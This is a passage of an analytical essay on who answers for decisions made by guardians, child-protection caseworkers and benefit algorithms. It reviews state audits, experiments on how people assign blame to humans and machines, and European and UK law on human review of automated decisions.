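The courts have since sped up their investigations, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Recommendation Updates*, but they have not started the regular review of guardianships that the auditors wanted, citing a lack of staff and resources.

A Texas state team that visits courts to check their guardianship files reviewed 7,590 in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Texas Office of Court Administration's *Guardianship Abuse, Fraud, and Exploitation Deterrence Program Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. The team recommended closing 2,921 of them and found that 474 of the people listed as under guardianship were dead. About a third of the 4,669 active cases lacked a required report. Inventories were missing in 41% of cases and annual accounts in 40%, presumably counting only the guardianships that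 needed them. Most of the files came from 22 counties that the team had chosen because they did badly in their first review. But the Texas State Auditor's Office gives almost the same share of cases lacking a required report, 33%, for the much wider set of reviews in 2022 and 2023.

The state auditor had also criticised the team for not following up. In those two years, the team had reported to courts 387 cases of possible abuse, fraud or other danger, but it had never gone back to any county to see what the courts did about them. It has now returned to the 22 counties, where compliance had improved by 11% on average. Some improvement was likely anyway, because the team had picked the counties with the worst results. Still, the visits revealed that courts had resolved about half of the cases the team had marked for immediate attention.

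Florida has a separate regulator for professional guardians. In January 2025 the state's Auditor General found that this office could not effectively check whether private guardians met its standards, and had found much the same in 2020. The auditors compared the office's oversight to letting students grade themselves, the Miami Herald reported. Seven of the audit's 11 findings were still open in July (Faraj, 2025, *Six-Month Follow-up to Auditor General Report No. 2025-092*). The office received 174 complaints in two years about the state's 566 professional guardians but rarely took action, according to WOKV, a Florida broadcaster.

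The judges who oversee guardians can have interests of their own, too. New York Focus' *Patronage Never Left* (2025) describes how New York courts give lucrative appointments as fiduciaries, including guardians, to politically connected lawyers, some of whom influence who becomes a judge. A judge who owes her position partly to a lawyer's party is badly placed to discipline that lawyer.

None of these audits assessed whether guardians decided well, and filing records are weak evidence of that, because a devoted daughter may file nothing and a guardian who never visits may file on time. The audits are better evidence about accountability, because a court isn't holding anybody to account if it receives no report or ignores a missing one. A court may learn very little even from a punctual report, and one Minnesota judicial officer thought the main use of the reports was that "you at least know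 people are still alive".

### People who receive someone else's benefits

Millions of Americans have a *representative payee*, a person or organisation that receives their federal benefits and spends the money on their behalf. The agency that pays the benefits appoints the payee without a court hearing. The payee may also be the beneficiary's guardian, but this was true of only 1% of Social Security beneficiaries over 50 when GAO examined the arrangements in 2010.

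The Social Security Administration checked the names of people applying to be payees against lists of prisoners and fugitives, and required most payees to submit an annual accounting form. The agency that pays federal employees' pensions did not check names against those lists. It sent guardians who acted as payees a short, optional survey and left the monitoring to local courts. In 2018 Congress exempted spouses, and most parents who live with the beneficiary, from the Social Security form.

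In 11 of GAO's 20 abuse cases, courts and federal agencies communicated badly or not at all about an abusive guardian, which allowed the guardian to keep exploiting the same person or others. A person with both a guardian and a payee has a court and a federal agency looking after her interests, but each may know only part of what is happening.

### Caseworkers in child protection

Child protection workers answer mainly to their supervisors, and to a judge once a case reaches court. *West Virginia Did Not Comply With Intake, Screening, Assessment, and Investigation Requirements* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), tested how well this works in one state. The auditors randomly sampled 100 of the 23,759 reports of abuse or neglect that West Virginia had accepted for assessment in the year to September 2024. The state agency had broken at least one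 requirement in 91 of the 100. The auditors put the rate for all 23,759 reports at between 85% and 95%, with 90% confidence.

That figure combines failures of very different kinds:

- In 74 cases, the file did not show that the agency had sent parents the required letter about the outcome.
- In 61, workers finished the assessment late, in one case by 496 days.
- In 41, they interviewed children or adults late, or left no record of an interview.
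- In six, a worker recorded a danger on the safety checklist but concluded that the child was safe, which state policy forbids. Officials agreed that three of those conclusions were wrong.

State officials said overloaded staff put seeing children before sending letters, which is a sensible priority. But a parent who never receives the letter may not learn that the agency has found her responsible for abuse, or that she can appeal.

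The late interviews also weaken the usual argument for human decision-makers, which is that they can explain themselves. None of the 41 files contained a reason for the late or missing interview, and the agency could offer only general reasons, such as high caseloads. A caseworker could have explained each delay at the time, but nobody made sure she wrote the reason down.

HHS OIG recommended changing the software so that a worker could no longer record a child as safe after identifying a danger. The state agreed and requested the change but had no completion date. The inspector general thus responded to poor human judgment by proposing to remove workers' power to depart from the checklist. The change would prevent errors like the three that officials admitted, but a worker who ticked a danger box out of caution and then found a good explanation could no longer record the child as safe.

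West Virginia is not a typical state. The auditors chose it partly because of the death of Kyneddi Miller, a 14-year-old found skeletal at her home in 2024. According to News From The States, reporters discovered that child protection workers and the police had known of her, but officials said they had no record of a referral. The audit could not have detected such a failure because it sampled only reports the agency had recorded and accepted.

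Strict rules can also make records less truthful. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research by Emily Bosk and Megan Feely on two states that used the same checklist to rate families' risk. In one state, workers filled it in and then mostly relied on their own judgment. In the other, they had to follow the result, and some changed the scores to get the outcome they thought was right. Those workers may have been right about the family, but anyone reviewing the file would see a made-up justification instead of the worker's actual reasons.

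### The law's shields

Families who sue may find that the law protects the people who failed them. The best-known American case is *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Joshua DeShaney was four when his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. County social workers in Wisconsin had received several reports of abuse, and one had visited repeatedly and noted suspicious injuries. The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights, because the Due Process Clause restrains the state from harming people but does not generally require it to protect them from private violence. The state does owe some protection to people it has taken into custody, and the Court left states free to allow claims under their own laws.

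A family seldom has a constitutional claim when a caseworker ignores a warning about a child living at home, so replacing the caseworker's judgment with a risk score takes away little constitutional recourse.

When caseworkers intervene, immunity often protects them from paying damages. Federal courts commonly give social workers absolute immunity for asking a court to take a child into care, because they see this as similar to a prosecutor's work. For investigations and emergency removals, social workers usually have only qualified immunity, which fails if they violated a clearly established right. Many courts also protect guardians for acts that a judge ordered or approved. A court can still reverse a decision when immunity bars damages, so a parent may get her child back without compensation.

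Minnesota recently reduced guardians' protection from liability. Until 2024, a guardian faced "no personal or monetary liability" for failing to meet the person's needs for care and comfort. A guardian is now liable for harm caused by gross negligence or by reckless or wilful misconduct. Several people told the Office of the Legislative Auditor that the change was discouraging guardians from taking cases, and one professional guardian had stopped taking new ones. The auditors had no figures on how many others did the same, but if many are discouraged, judges will be even more reluctant to remove bad guardians.

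### How well people predict each other's wishes

The evidence so far covers whether anyone checks on guardians, but not how well they make substituted judgments. Historically, many did not try to make them. Barclay points out that guardians used to assume that someone who lacked capacity had no wishes worth considering.

Researchers can test substituted judgment while patients can still answer for themselves. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 such studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006). Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates who would decide for them, often close relatives, tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

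Relatives do only modestly better than chance, since tossing a coin between accepting and refusing treatment would be right half the time. A professional guardian with many clients may well do worse, but these studies did not test that. They also did not cover decisions about where to live or whom to see, which take up much of a guardian's work.

These results led some bioethicists to propose a *patient preference predictor*, an idea Annette Rid and David Wendler developed in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatments they would want and record characteristics such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate how likely a patient was to want a treatment. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues suggested a more personal version that would use a language model trained on the patient's own writing and other records.

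One objection to replacing guardians with algorithms is that nobody would answer for the decision. A daughter who refuses a feeding tube for her mother can explain why, and a doctor or judge can ask about the conversation she remembers. A predictor gives only a probability. If 80% of similar patients would refuse the tube and the hospital always follows the majority, it will make the wrong choice for the other 20%, and nobody who knew them will be there to argue that they were different.

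Rid and Wendler reply that the predictor could inform relatives, who would still make the decision. This keeps a person answerable, although a relative under strain may just accept the number. The objection also assumes more accountability than relatives face today. Hospitals rarely find out whether a relative guessed the patient's wishes correctly, because by then the patient cannot tell them. Researchers can measure a predictor's accuracy before anyone relies on it, as they can with a risk score, but that does not justify the decision about any one patient.

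### The five questions for human guardians

A court order names the guardian, so it is easy to tell who decided in a single case, but it is much harder to follow one guardian across many cases. State auditors in Texas sampled 55 active guardianships and found that nine were missing from the state's register. Florida launched a guardianship database in 2024, but *Florida Professional Guardianship Information* (2025), a study by the legislature's research office, OPPAGA, reports that it has no identifier linking a guardian to all her cases. So a court that finds one neglected person may not know who else the same guardian is responsible for.

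A guardian must explain her own decisions, but Minnesota does not require her to tell the court what she did during the year for the person under guardianship. The annual reporting form asks her to rate that person's mental, physical and social condition on a five-point scale, and several guardians said they did not understand how to use the scale.

A judge can question a guardian about her reasons, but in practice the court relies mostly on what the guardian chooses to report. One guardian told Minnesota's auditors that someone who was "screwing up" would not say so in the annual report.

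The judge can also narrow the guardian's powers, replace the guardian or end the guardianship. But somebody usually has to ask, and people who had escaped guardianship described how hard it was to be taken seriously and to find a lawyer. Judges also often lack the information they need to avoid appointing a bad guardian. Of those surveyed, 54% said they rarely or never learned whether another court had removed a proposed guardian for misconduct or similar cause.

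The person under guardianship is the first to suffer from a bad decision. Whether the guardian also faces consequences depends largely on whether money is missing. The Missouri taxi driver went to prison for eight years. Inspectors for the Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller of Palm Beach County, Florida, identified $515,305 in financial problems in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly questionable spending and misreported assets in guardianship cases. An inspection of the accounts won't catch a guardian who spends the money properly but never visits.

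## Experiments on whom people blame

Courts seldom penalize guardians and caseworkers for bad decisions, but the public may still blame them. An official might hope to avoid that blame by handing the decision to a machine. Experimenters can test whether this works by describing the same harm to every participant and changing only who or what made the decision. Real scandals are a poor test because no two involve the same harm.

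Most of these experiments give participants a *vignette*, a short written story about a decision, and ask whom they blame when the decision turns out badly. Several teams *preregistered* their experiments, which means they recorded their predictions before analysing the answers and could not change those predictions to fit the results.

### Agencies and companies that discriminate

*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment in the Netherlands that asked 2,483 people how responsible a public organisation was for discrimination by a human or by an algorithm. Participants held the organisation no less responsible when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did. They held it more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had.

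An agency that automates a decision may therefore still be blamed for it, though perhaps less if it outsources the algorithm. Governments buy most of their algorithms from private companies, and the decision to buy is their own. The result may also partly reflect the Dutch setting, because the childcare benefits scandal had already made discrimination by a government agency's software national news.

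People seem more lenient towards companies that use algorithms. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports eight studies on employers that discriminated by gender when hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible, because they thought an algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. They were also less willing to consider the company legally liable. Perhaps people judge a company by its motives but expect a public body to treat citizens equally regardless of motive. Neither paper tested that explanation.

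Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tested whether explaining an AI system's decision changes whom people blame, as part of three studies with 1,153 participants in total. Simple explanations did not change how much participants blamed the system, its developers or its users. When the explanation showed that the system had relied on a feature such as race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more, but not the system. Explanations therefore raised blame only when they revealed something plainly objectionable, and they would not reveal that a care formula had left out a medical condition.

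### Officials who take a machine's advice

Legal scholars have suspected that judges who follow a risk score can deflect blame onto it if things go wrong, while judges who reject a score that proves correct have to explain why. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested both predictions in two preregistered experiments on three American samples.

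Participants read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the other six, an algorithm, a probation officer or both advise the judge, who either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

The first experiment pooled samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Compared with deciding alone, following the algorithm raised blame on the judge by 9% of the scale, and rejecting it raised blame by about 6%. Blame did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm, the probation officer or both. Participants did blame the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. All these effects were small, at 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations, and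 they did not change how likely participants were to vote for the judge. In the second experiment, with 1,423 people and only three versions of the story, the effects were smaller and not statistically significant.

Following the algorithm's advice therefore did not shield the judge from blame, and rejecting it did not bring extra blame. That should reassure officials who can override a score, although they may still defer to the algorithm if they expect to be blamed. But when the judge rejected the algorithm's advice, the people who most trusted experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted experts least.

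The second experiment also suggests why following the algorithm did not help. Participants who read that the judge had followed it were more likely to think the judge should have relied more on personal judgment, and those who thought so assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues caution that this part of the analysis is not very robust, but the explanation fits comments from some participants, who stressed that judging was the judge's job.

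The same reasoning would apply to guardians and social workers, whom the law also expects to use their own judgment. It applies much less to an assessor who has no power to depart from a formula, because nobody can accuse her of giving up a judgment she was never allowed to make.

People without an official duty to judge are sometimes punished less for acting badly if they were advised to do so. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had participants make real choices that were either selfish or generous, some after reading advice from a person or an AI system. Other participants, the evaluators, could then give up some of their own money to punish them. Evaluators punished selfish people less if they had read advice to be selfish than if they had read no advice, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. Evaluators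 considered people who followed selfish advice more responsible if it came from an AI system than if it came from a person, but did not punish them more.

### Handing over the whole decision

A judge or an adviser's client still makes the final choice, but participants in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) could hand over a task completely. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles. Each then chose whether to let their own answers or a substitute's determine if another participant received extra money. The substitute was another person for 76 of them and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had set the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room.

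The participants who stood to gain or lose could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4. They had to say in advance what they would do in each situation. These were the average adjustments they set for a bad outcome:

| Substitute available | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | +7.29 | +8.26 | 0.97 |
| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 | 4.43 |

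The 4.43-unit difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but the 0.97-unit difference was not (p = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that delegating to a machine helps people avoid punishment more than delegating to a person does. However, all four averages are positive, so participants on average rewarded choosers even after a bad outcome, and avoiding punishment meant getting about 44 cents more.

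Also, a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. The two differences are 3.46 units apart, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 2.7 units for that gap. If the groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that machines offer better protection than people.

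The choosers themselves did not seem to see an advantage in blaming a machine. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Choosers who thought they had made many mistakes were the most likely to delegate, which was a sensible way to help the other participant.

### Why the results differ

These five sets of experiments differ in several ways at once:

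| Experiment | Who is judged | What went wrong | What participants did | Result with a machine instead of a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Public organisation | Discrimination | Gave an opinion | No less responsibility |
| Bigman and colleagues | Company | Discrimination | Gave an opinion | Less outrage and responsibility |
| Ozer and colleagues | Judge | Fatal accident | Gave an opinion | No significant difference |
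| Leib and colleagues | Private individual | Selfish choice | Paid to punish | More responsibility, same punishment |
| Feier and colleagues | Private individual | Wrong answer | Changed someone's pay | Slightly more lenient, on weak evidence |

Real money does not explain the disagreement, because the two experiments that used it had different results. It can still change what researchers find. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, AI advice made people look worse in evaluators' stated opinions, but that difference did not carry over when evaluators had to pay to act on those opinions.

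Whether participants are judging a person or an organisation does not seem to matter much, since the two experiments on organisations also had conflicting results. The type of harm may matter more. People object to discrimination partly because of the prejudice they see behind it, so discrimination by a machine can look more innocent. In the puzzle experiment nobody meant any harm, and the algorithm was as good as the people it replaced, so a wrong answer was mostly bad luck. The judge, by contrast, had a duty to assess the danger and kept the final decision.

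A care formula that gives someone too few hours combines several of these situations: a public agency is responsible, a machine makes the decision, and the harm comes from a mistake. *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tested a similar case. It asked 5,000 Americans about an unemployment agency that wrongly flags an eligible person's claim as possible fraud and denies it. When officials had flagged the claim, 41.5% of participants called the process unfair, compared with 70% when an AI algorithm had flagged it.

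The study's design explains some of that gap. Every participant had already read a story about hiring, and those who had read about an AI recruiter were more likely to condemn the second algorithm. Among participants whose first story had a human recruiter, 65% still called the algorithm's process unfair. Participants were no more likely to suspect the algorithm of bias than to suspect the officials, but 72% thought the algorithm would make too many mistakes, compared with 56% for the officials.

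### From blame to complaints and compensation

Treyger and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if the agency had denied their own claim for benefits. Among those who thought the process unfair, 87% said they would probably complain or appeal against the algorithm, compared with 80% against the officials. More were also willing to join a class action in the algorithm's case (61% compared with 56%), but willingness to file a lawsuit did not differ significantly.

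These percentages understate the contrast because they leave out everyone who thought the process was fair. Of all the participants who read about the algorithm, about 61% both called the process unfair and said they would probably complain or appeal, compared with about 33% of those who read about the officials.

If people behaved as they say they would, automation would bring many more errors to a tribunal's attention. But an appeal takes much longer than ticking a box in a survey, and it may require a lawyer. Some people who depend on care or have a guardian cannot complain without help, and they may need it from the person they want to complain about.

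Blaming a machine can also cost a victim money. In American negligence cases, a jury may divide the fault among the people and companies involved but cannot assign any to a computer system. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a scam using a cloned voice. At first they could divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system.

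The researchers then explained that the system could not legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the blame again. In 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed the system, depending on how the researchers calculated it, the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. The experiment shows that blame can shift in this way, but the range is too wide to establish how often it does.

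Suppose a juror moves 10% of the fault for a $100,000 injury from the system to the victim, who had none before. Under *comparative negligence*, the victim's compensation falls to $90,000. Under the stricter rule of *contributory negligence*, the victim gets nothing. Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants rules like these and showed them the payments on a live calculator, but the participants rarely changed their answers.

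The victims in these stories had sometimes contributed to their own misfortune, for example by failing to check whether a phone call was genuine. A disabled person whose hours a formula has cut usually did nothing to cause the cut, so jurors would have less reason to blame her. The assessor who entered her answers is more like the user, and some of the machine's blame could shift to the assessor, making the assessor a moral crumple zone.

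Whether people blame an assessor for a formula's mistake may depend on how free she was to decide. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which either a person or an AI system tells the other to make money, and the other decides to hack banks. Participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. An assessor who only types in answers has much less freedom than the hacker, so this result does not show that people would blame her for the formula's mistake.

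### Who people want to answer for the decision

Few experiments examine who should have to explain an automated decision. In one from China, 978 people read about a city that uses an AI system to calculate welfare payments, which city staff then confirm. The researchers varied who had to answer for the system (the system itself, its developers or the staff) and who supervised them (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants rated how much they trusted and accepted the arrangement and how fair it seemed.

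Participants preferred the staff to the developers, and either group to the AI system. They also preferred citizens as supervisors to political leaders or experts. Most of the differences were tiny. For instance, trust in the staff was about 0.15 standard deviations higher than trust in the developers, and trust in humans in general was only 0.03 higher than trust in the AI system. Nothing had gone wrong yet in the story, and people might care more about who answers for a system after it has denied someone a payment.

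The preference for staff is a problem for agencies that automate, because the staff who confirm a figure may understand it no better than the Arkansas officials understood their algorithm. A department could satisfy the public by naming an official to answer questions, even if that official could not answer them usefully.

Recent experiments set in child protection mostly test whether people would accept an automated system. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) compares 842 senior Finnish administrators with 3,245 citizens. Both groups considered automated decisions in child protection more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when a human kept some discretion, and the effects were larger among the administrators. In *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care*, Gibbons (2025) registered a British experiment in which members of the public imagine being council workers and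 choose between two programs that predict whether a child will come to harm. Neither experiment measures whom people would blame if a program missed a child in danger or led a social worker to separate a family without good reason.

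## Whether a human reviewer restores accountability

Lawmakers who worry about automated decisions usually respond by keeping a person in charge. A computer may calculate the score or the budget, but an official has to approve it, or at least be available if the affected person objects. The official is supposed to catch mistakes, consider what the calculation left out and answer for the result. Whether this works depends on what legally counts as human involvement and on what reviewers do in practice.

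### What European and British law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A large cut in home care would have such an effect. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for benefits, because a parliament can authorise an agency to automate its decisions.

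The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an agency could pay someone to click "approve" on every result. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, quotes European regulators who tried to close it by requiring that human oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's regulator likewise wrote that a decision can still count as automated after a human has "rubberstamped" it. Both the European and UK regulators hold that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must weigh all the relevant information.

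A lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her in general terms how its scoring worked but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the borrower would have no way to get the score explained, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have to.

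By the same reasoning, a risk score in child protection could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always followed it, even if a caseworker signed the form. But the Court did not set a percentage for "strongly", and the German court that referred the case had described lenders refusing almost everyone with a poor score. The reasoning applies less clearly to a caseworker who weighs a score against her own interview notes. To defend itself, an agency would need evidence of how its staff use the score, and a manual that lets them ignore it would not be enough.

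The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions. They must tell the people affected, let them comment, and give them a way to contest the decision and have a human intervene. Much of the protection for these decisions therefore comes afterwards and helps only people who object. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as most care assessments would. The Act also writes the regulator's test into law by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement".

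The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services. Under *Article 14*, developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Developers can add on-screen warnings, but they don't control how quickly an agency expects its reviewers to work through cases.

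These duties don't yet apply to benefit systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems already in use by then whose design doesn't change significantly, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A simple eligibility formula may fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover rules written only by people, a limit that Article 22 of the GDPR does not have.

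The AI Act also contains a right to an explanation. Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's text, a person harmed by a decision can ask the agency what part the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that this right matters only where the GDPR does not already provide one. It could therefore help someone whose caseworker formally made the decision but followed a score. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

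### Whether people can tell when the computer is wrong

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that they all depend on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that lawmakers rarely cite evidence that people can.

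Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people are poor at checking algorithms, because they follow inaccurate predictions and reject accurate ones. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust it more when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks part of the problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

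This criticism fits risk scores better than eligibility formulas. Much of Green's evidence comes from prediction tasks, in which researchers can compare a person's correction with what happened later. A nurse reviewing a care budget can notice that the formula has ignored someone's seizures without predicting anything. Green doubts that people can reliably add what an algorithm leaves out, because they start to give more weight to the factors it highlights. But the studies he cites for this mostly involve simulated bail and sentencing decisions, and they don't show that a nurse would overlook a condition she had seen for herself. She can't, however, see a fault in the program, such as the miscoding of cerebral palsy in Arkansas.

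Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Their Dutch participants imagined sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. They saw a personnel officer's written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10, which they were told predicted performance with 95% accuracy. Some were told that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

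| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies were not significant. In the third, the civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants. None of the studies found the general deference to computers that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected from research on pilots.

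The second study also tested for *selective adherence*, which means accepting advice when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score against the teacher when her name was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. The evidence is fairly thin, because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Most of the difference came from participants who got their advice from consultants (12.9% compared with 6.2%). For those who got it from the algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%, but the study was too small to establish that the source of the advice mattered.

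The civil servants, in contrast, were less likely to follow a low score against the teacher with the Moroccan name. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the Dutch government, and many of them mentioned the scandal. Those who hadn't known that public bodies use algorithms were about as likely to follow the algorithm as the consultants were. The civil servants' caution may therefore be due in large part to the news, and could fade.

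Participants in all three studies had one decision to make, contrary evidence on the same screen and nothing to lose by disagreeing. Few reviewers in a benefits office have these advantages. The studies show that people can resist a computer's advice in good conditions. But resisting advice is not the same as reviewing it well, and roughly nine in ten participants set aside a score they had been told was 95% accurate.

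Since 2011, Kentucky has required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. The economist Alex Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient bail decisions by about half in marginal cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting the algorithm to share the blame if the person they release commits another crime.

That explanation is inferred from the judges' decisions, since nobody recorded their motives. It also fits poorly with the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, in which the public blamed judges no less when they followed an algorithm. Both could be right, because judges may expect a protection that the public would not give them, or they may worry more about newspapers and election opponents than about the average survey participant.

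Kentucky's judges also departed from the scores at times. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe an earlier study by Megan Stevenson, who found that releases rose after the 2011 reform but that the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant and to override a similar score for a Black defendant. Overrides let a reviewer correct the algorithm's mistakes, but they can also let the reviewer's own prejudice back into the decision.

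### What a reviewer needs

*Rethinking the Loop*, a report by Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), the second of whom represented the Arkansas recipients, is more hopeful about human review of benefit decisions. It describes oversight as improving results and reducing harm, and cites Green in support, although he concludes nearly the opposite. The report is more convincing on the conditions reviewers need, while acknowledging that research has not yet established which methods work for benefits. Together with the regulators' tests, its advice suggests four requirements:

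- **Time.** Suppose an agency issues 10,000 care budgets a year and a proper review takes 45 minutes. That is 7,500 hours of work, or five full-time reviewers at 1,500 hours each. An agency that employs one reviewer has decided, whatever its policy says, that each person gets nine minutes.
- **Information.** The reviewer needs to know how the system reached its result and what it leaves out. She also needs evidence that did not come through the system, such as a visit or a doctor's letter. If she sees only the answers that went into the formula, she can confirm the arithmetic and little else.
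- **Authority.** She must be able to replace the result, and her replacement has to take effect. A reviewer who can only send a case back for reassessment will get the same number again if the fault lies in the rules.
- **No penalty for disagreeing.** Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override, but only a click to accept the computer's result. This leaves a useful record of overrides, but it also makes agreement the easy option for anyone with a full inbox. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the imbalance.

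Most agencies will find it hard to provide all this, because they often automate to save staff time. If a reviewer has to look at each case nearly as closely as a caseworker used to, most of the saving disappears. An agency can limit the work by reviewing only some decisions, such as budget cuts, but it will then miss people whose budgets stayed the same when their needs grew.

It is also hard to measure whether review is real. Regulators treat rare disagreement with the system as a sign that the decision is really automated, but a good reviewer may also rarely disagree. If a formula gets 40 of 1,000 budgets wrong, a perfect reviewer would change only those 40 and agree with the formula 96% of the time. A reviewer who changed 200 would look much more independent, but at least 160 of her changes would be to budgets that were right. The same problem affects the override rates that agencies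 publish for child protection scores.

A better test would be to slip some cases with known errors into the reviewer's pile and count how many she finds. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens. Green also mentions a promising change to the procedure, in which people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. In experiments, this improved how people worked with algorithms. The file would also show a court what the official thought before the algorithm could influence her.

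### When the reviewer is there in name only

If an agency will not meet these conditions, the person affected may be better off with no reviewer at all, because a human signature can take away rights under Article 22. If a computer alone sets a disabled man's budget, he can invoke the rules on automated decisions. But if an official spends 30 seconds approving the budget, the agency can argue that those rules don't apply. He would then have to prove that her review was a formality, and he is unlikely to know how long it took. The SCHUFA ruling and the UK's new definition make the agency's argument harder to win, but this only helps people who get as far as a regulator or a court.

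A nominal reviewer also changes who gets the blame. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. So did the police chief, who told a television programme that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, as Green recounts. The detective did a poor job, but he had not chosen to give officers a tool that was nearly always wrong. He is a good example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, except that he could have checked the system's match.

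Green objects more fundamentally that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Austria's public employment service had an algorithm for deciding what help to give job seekers, which it promoted as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the agency called it merely a "second opinion". In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court accepted the risk score partly because the sentencing judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green replies that a score is pointless if it doesn't change sentences, and that if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify its use.

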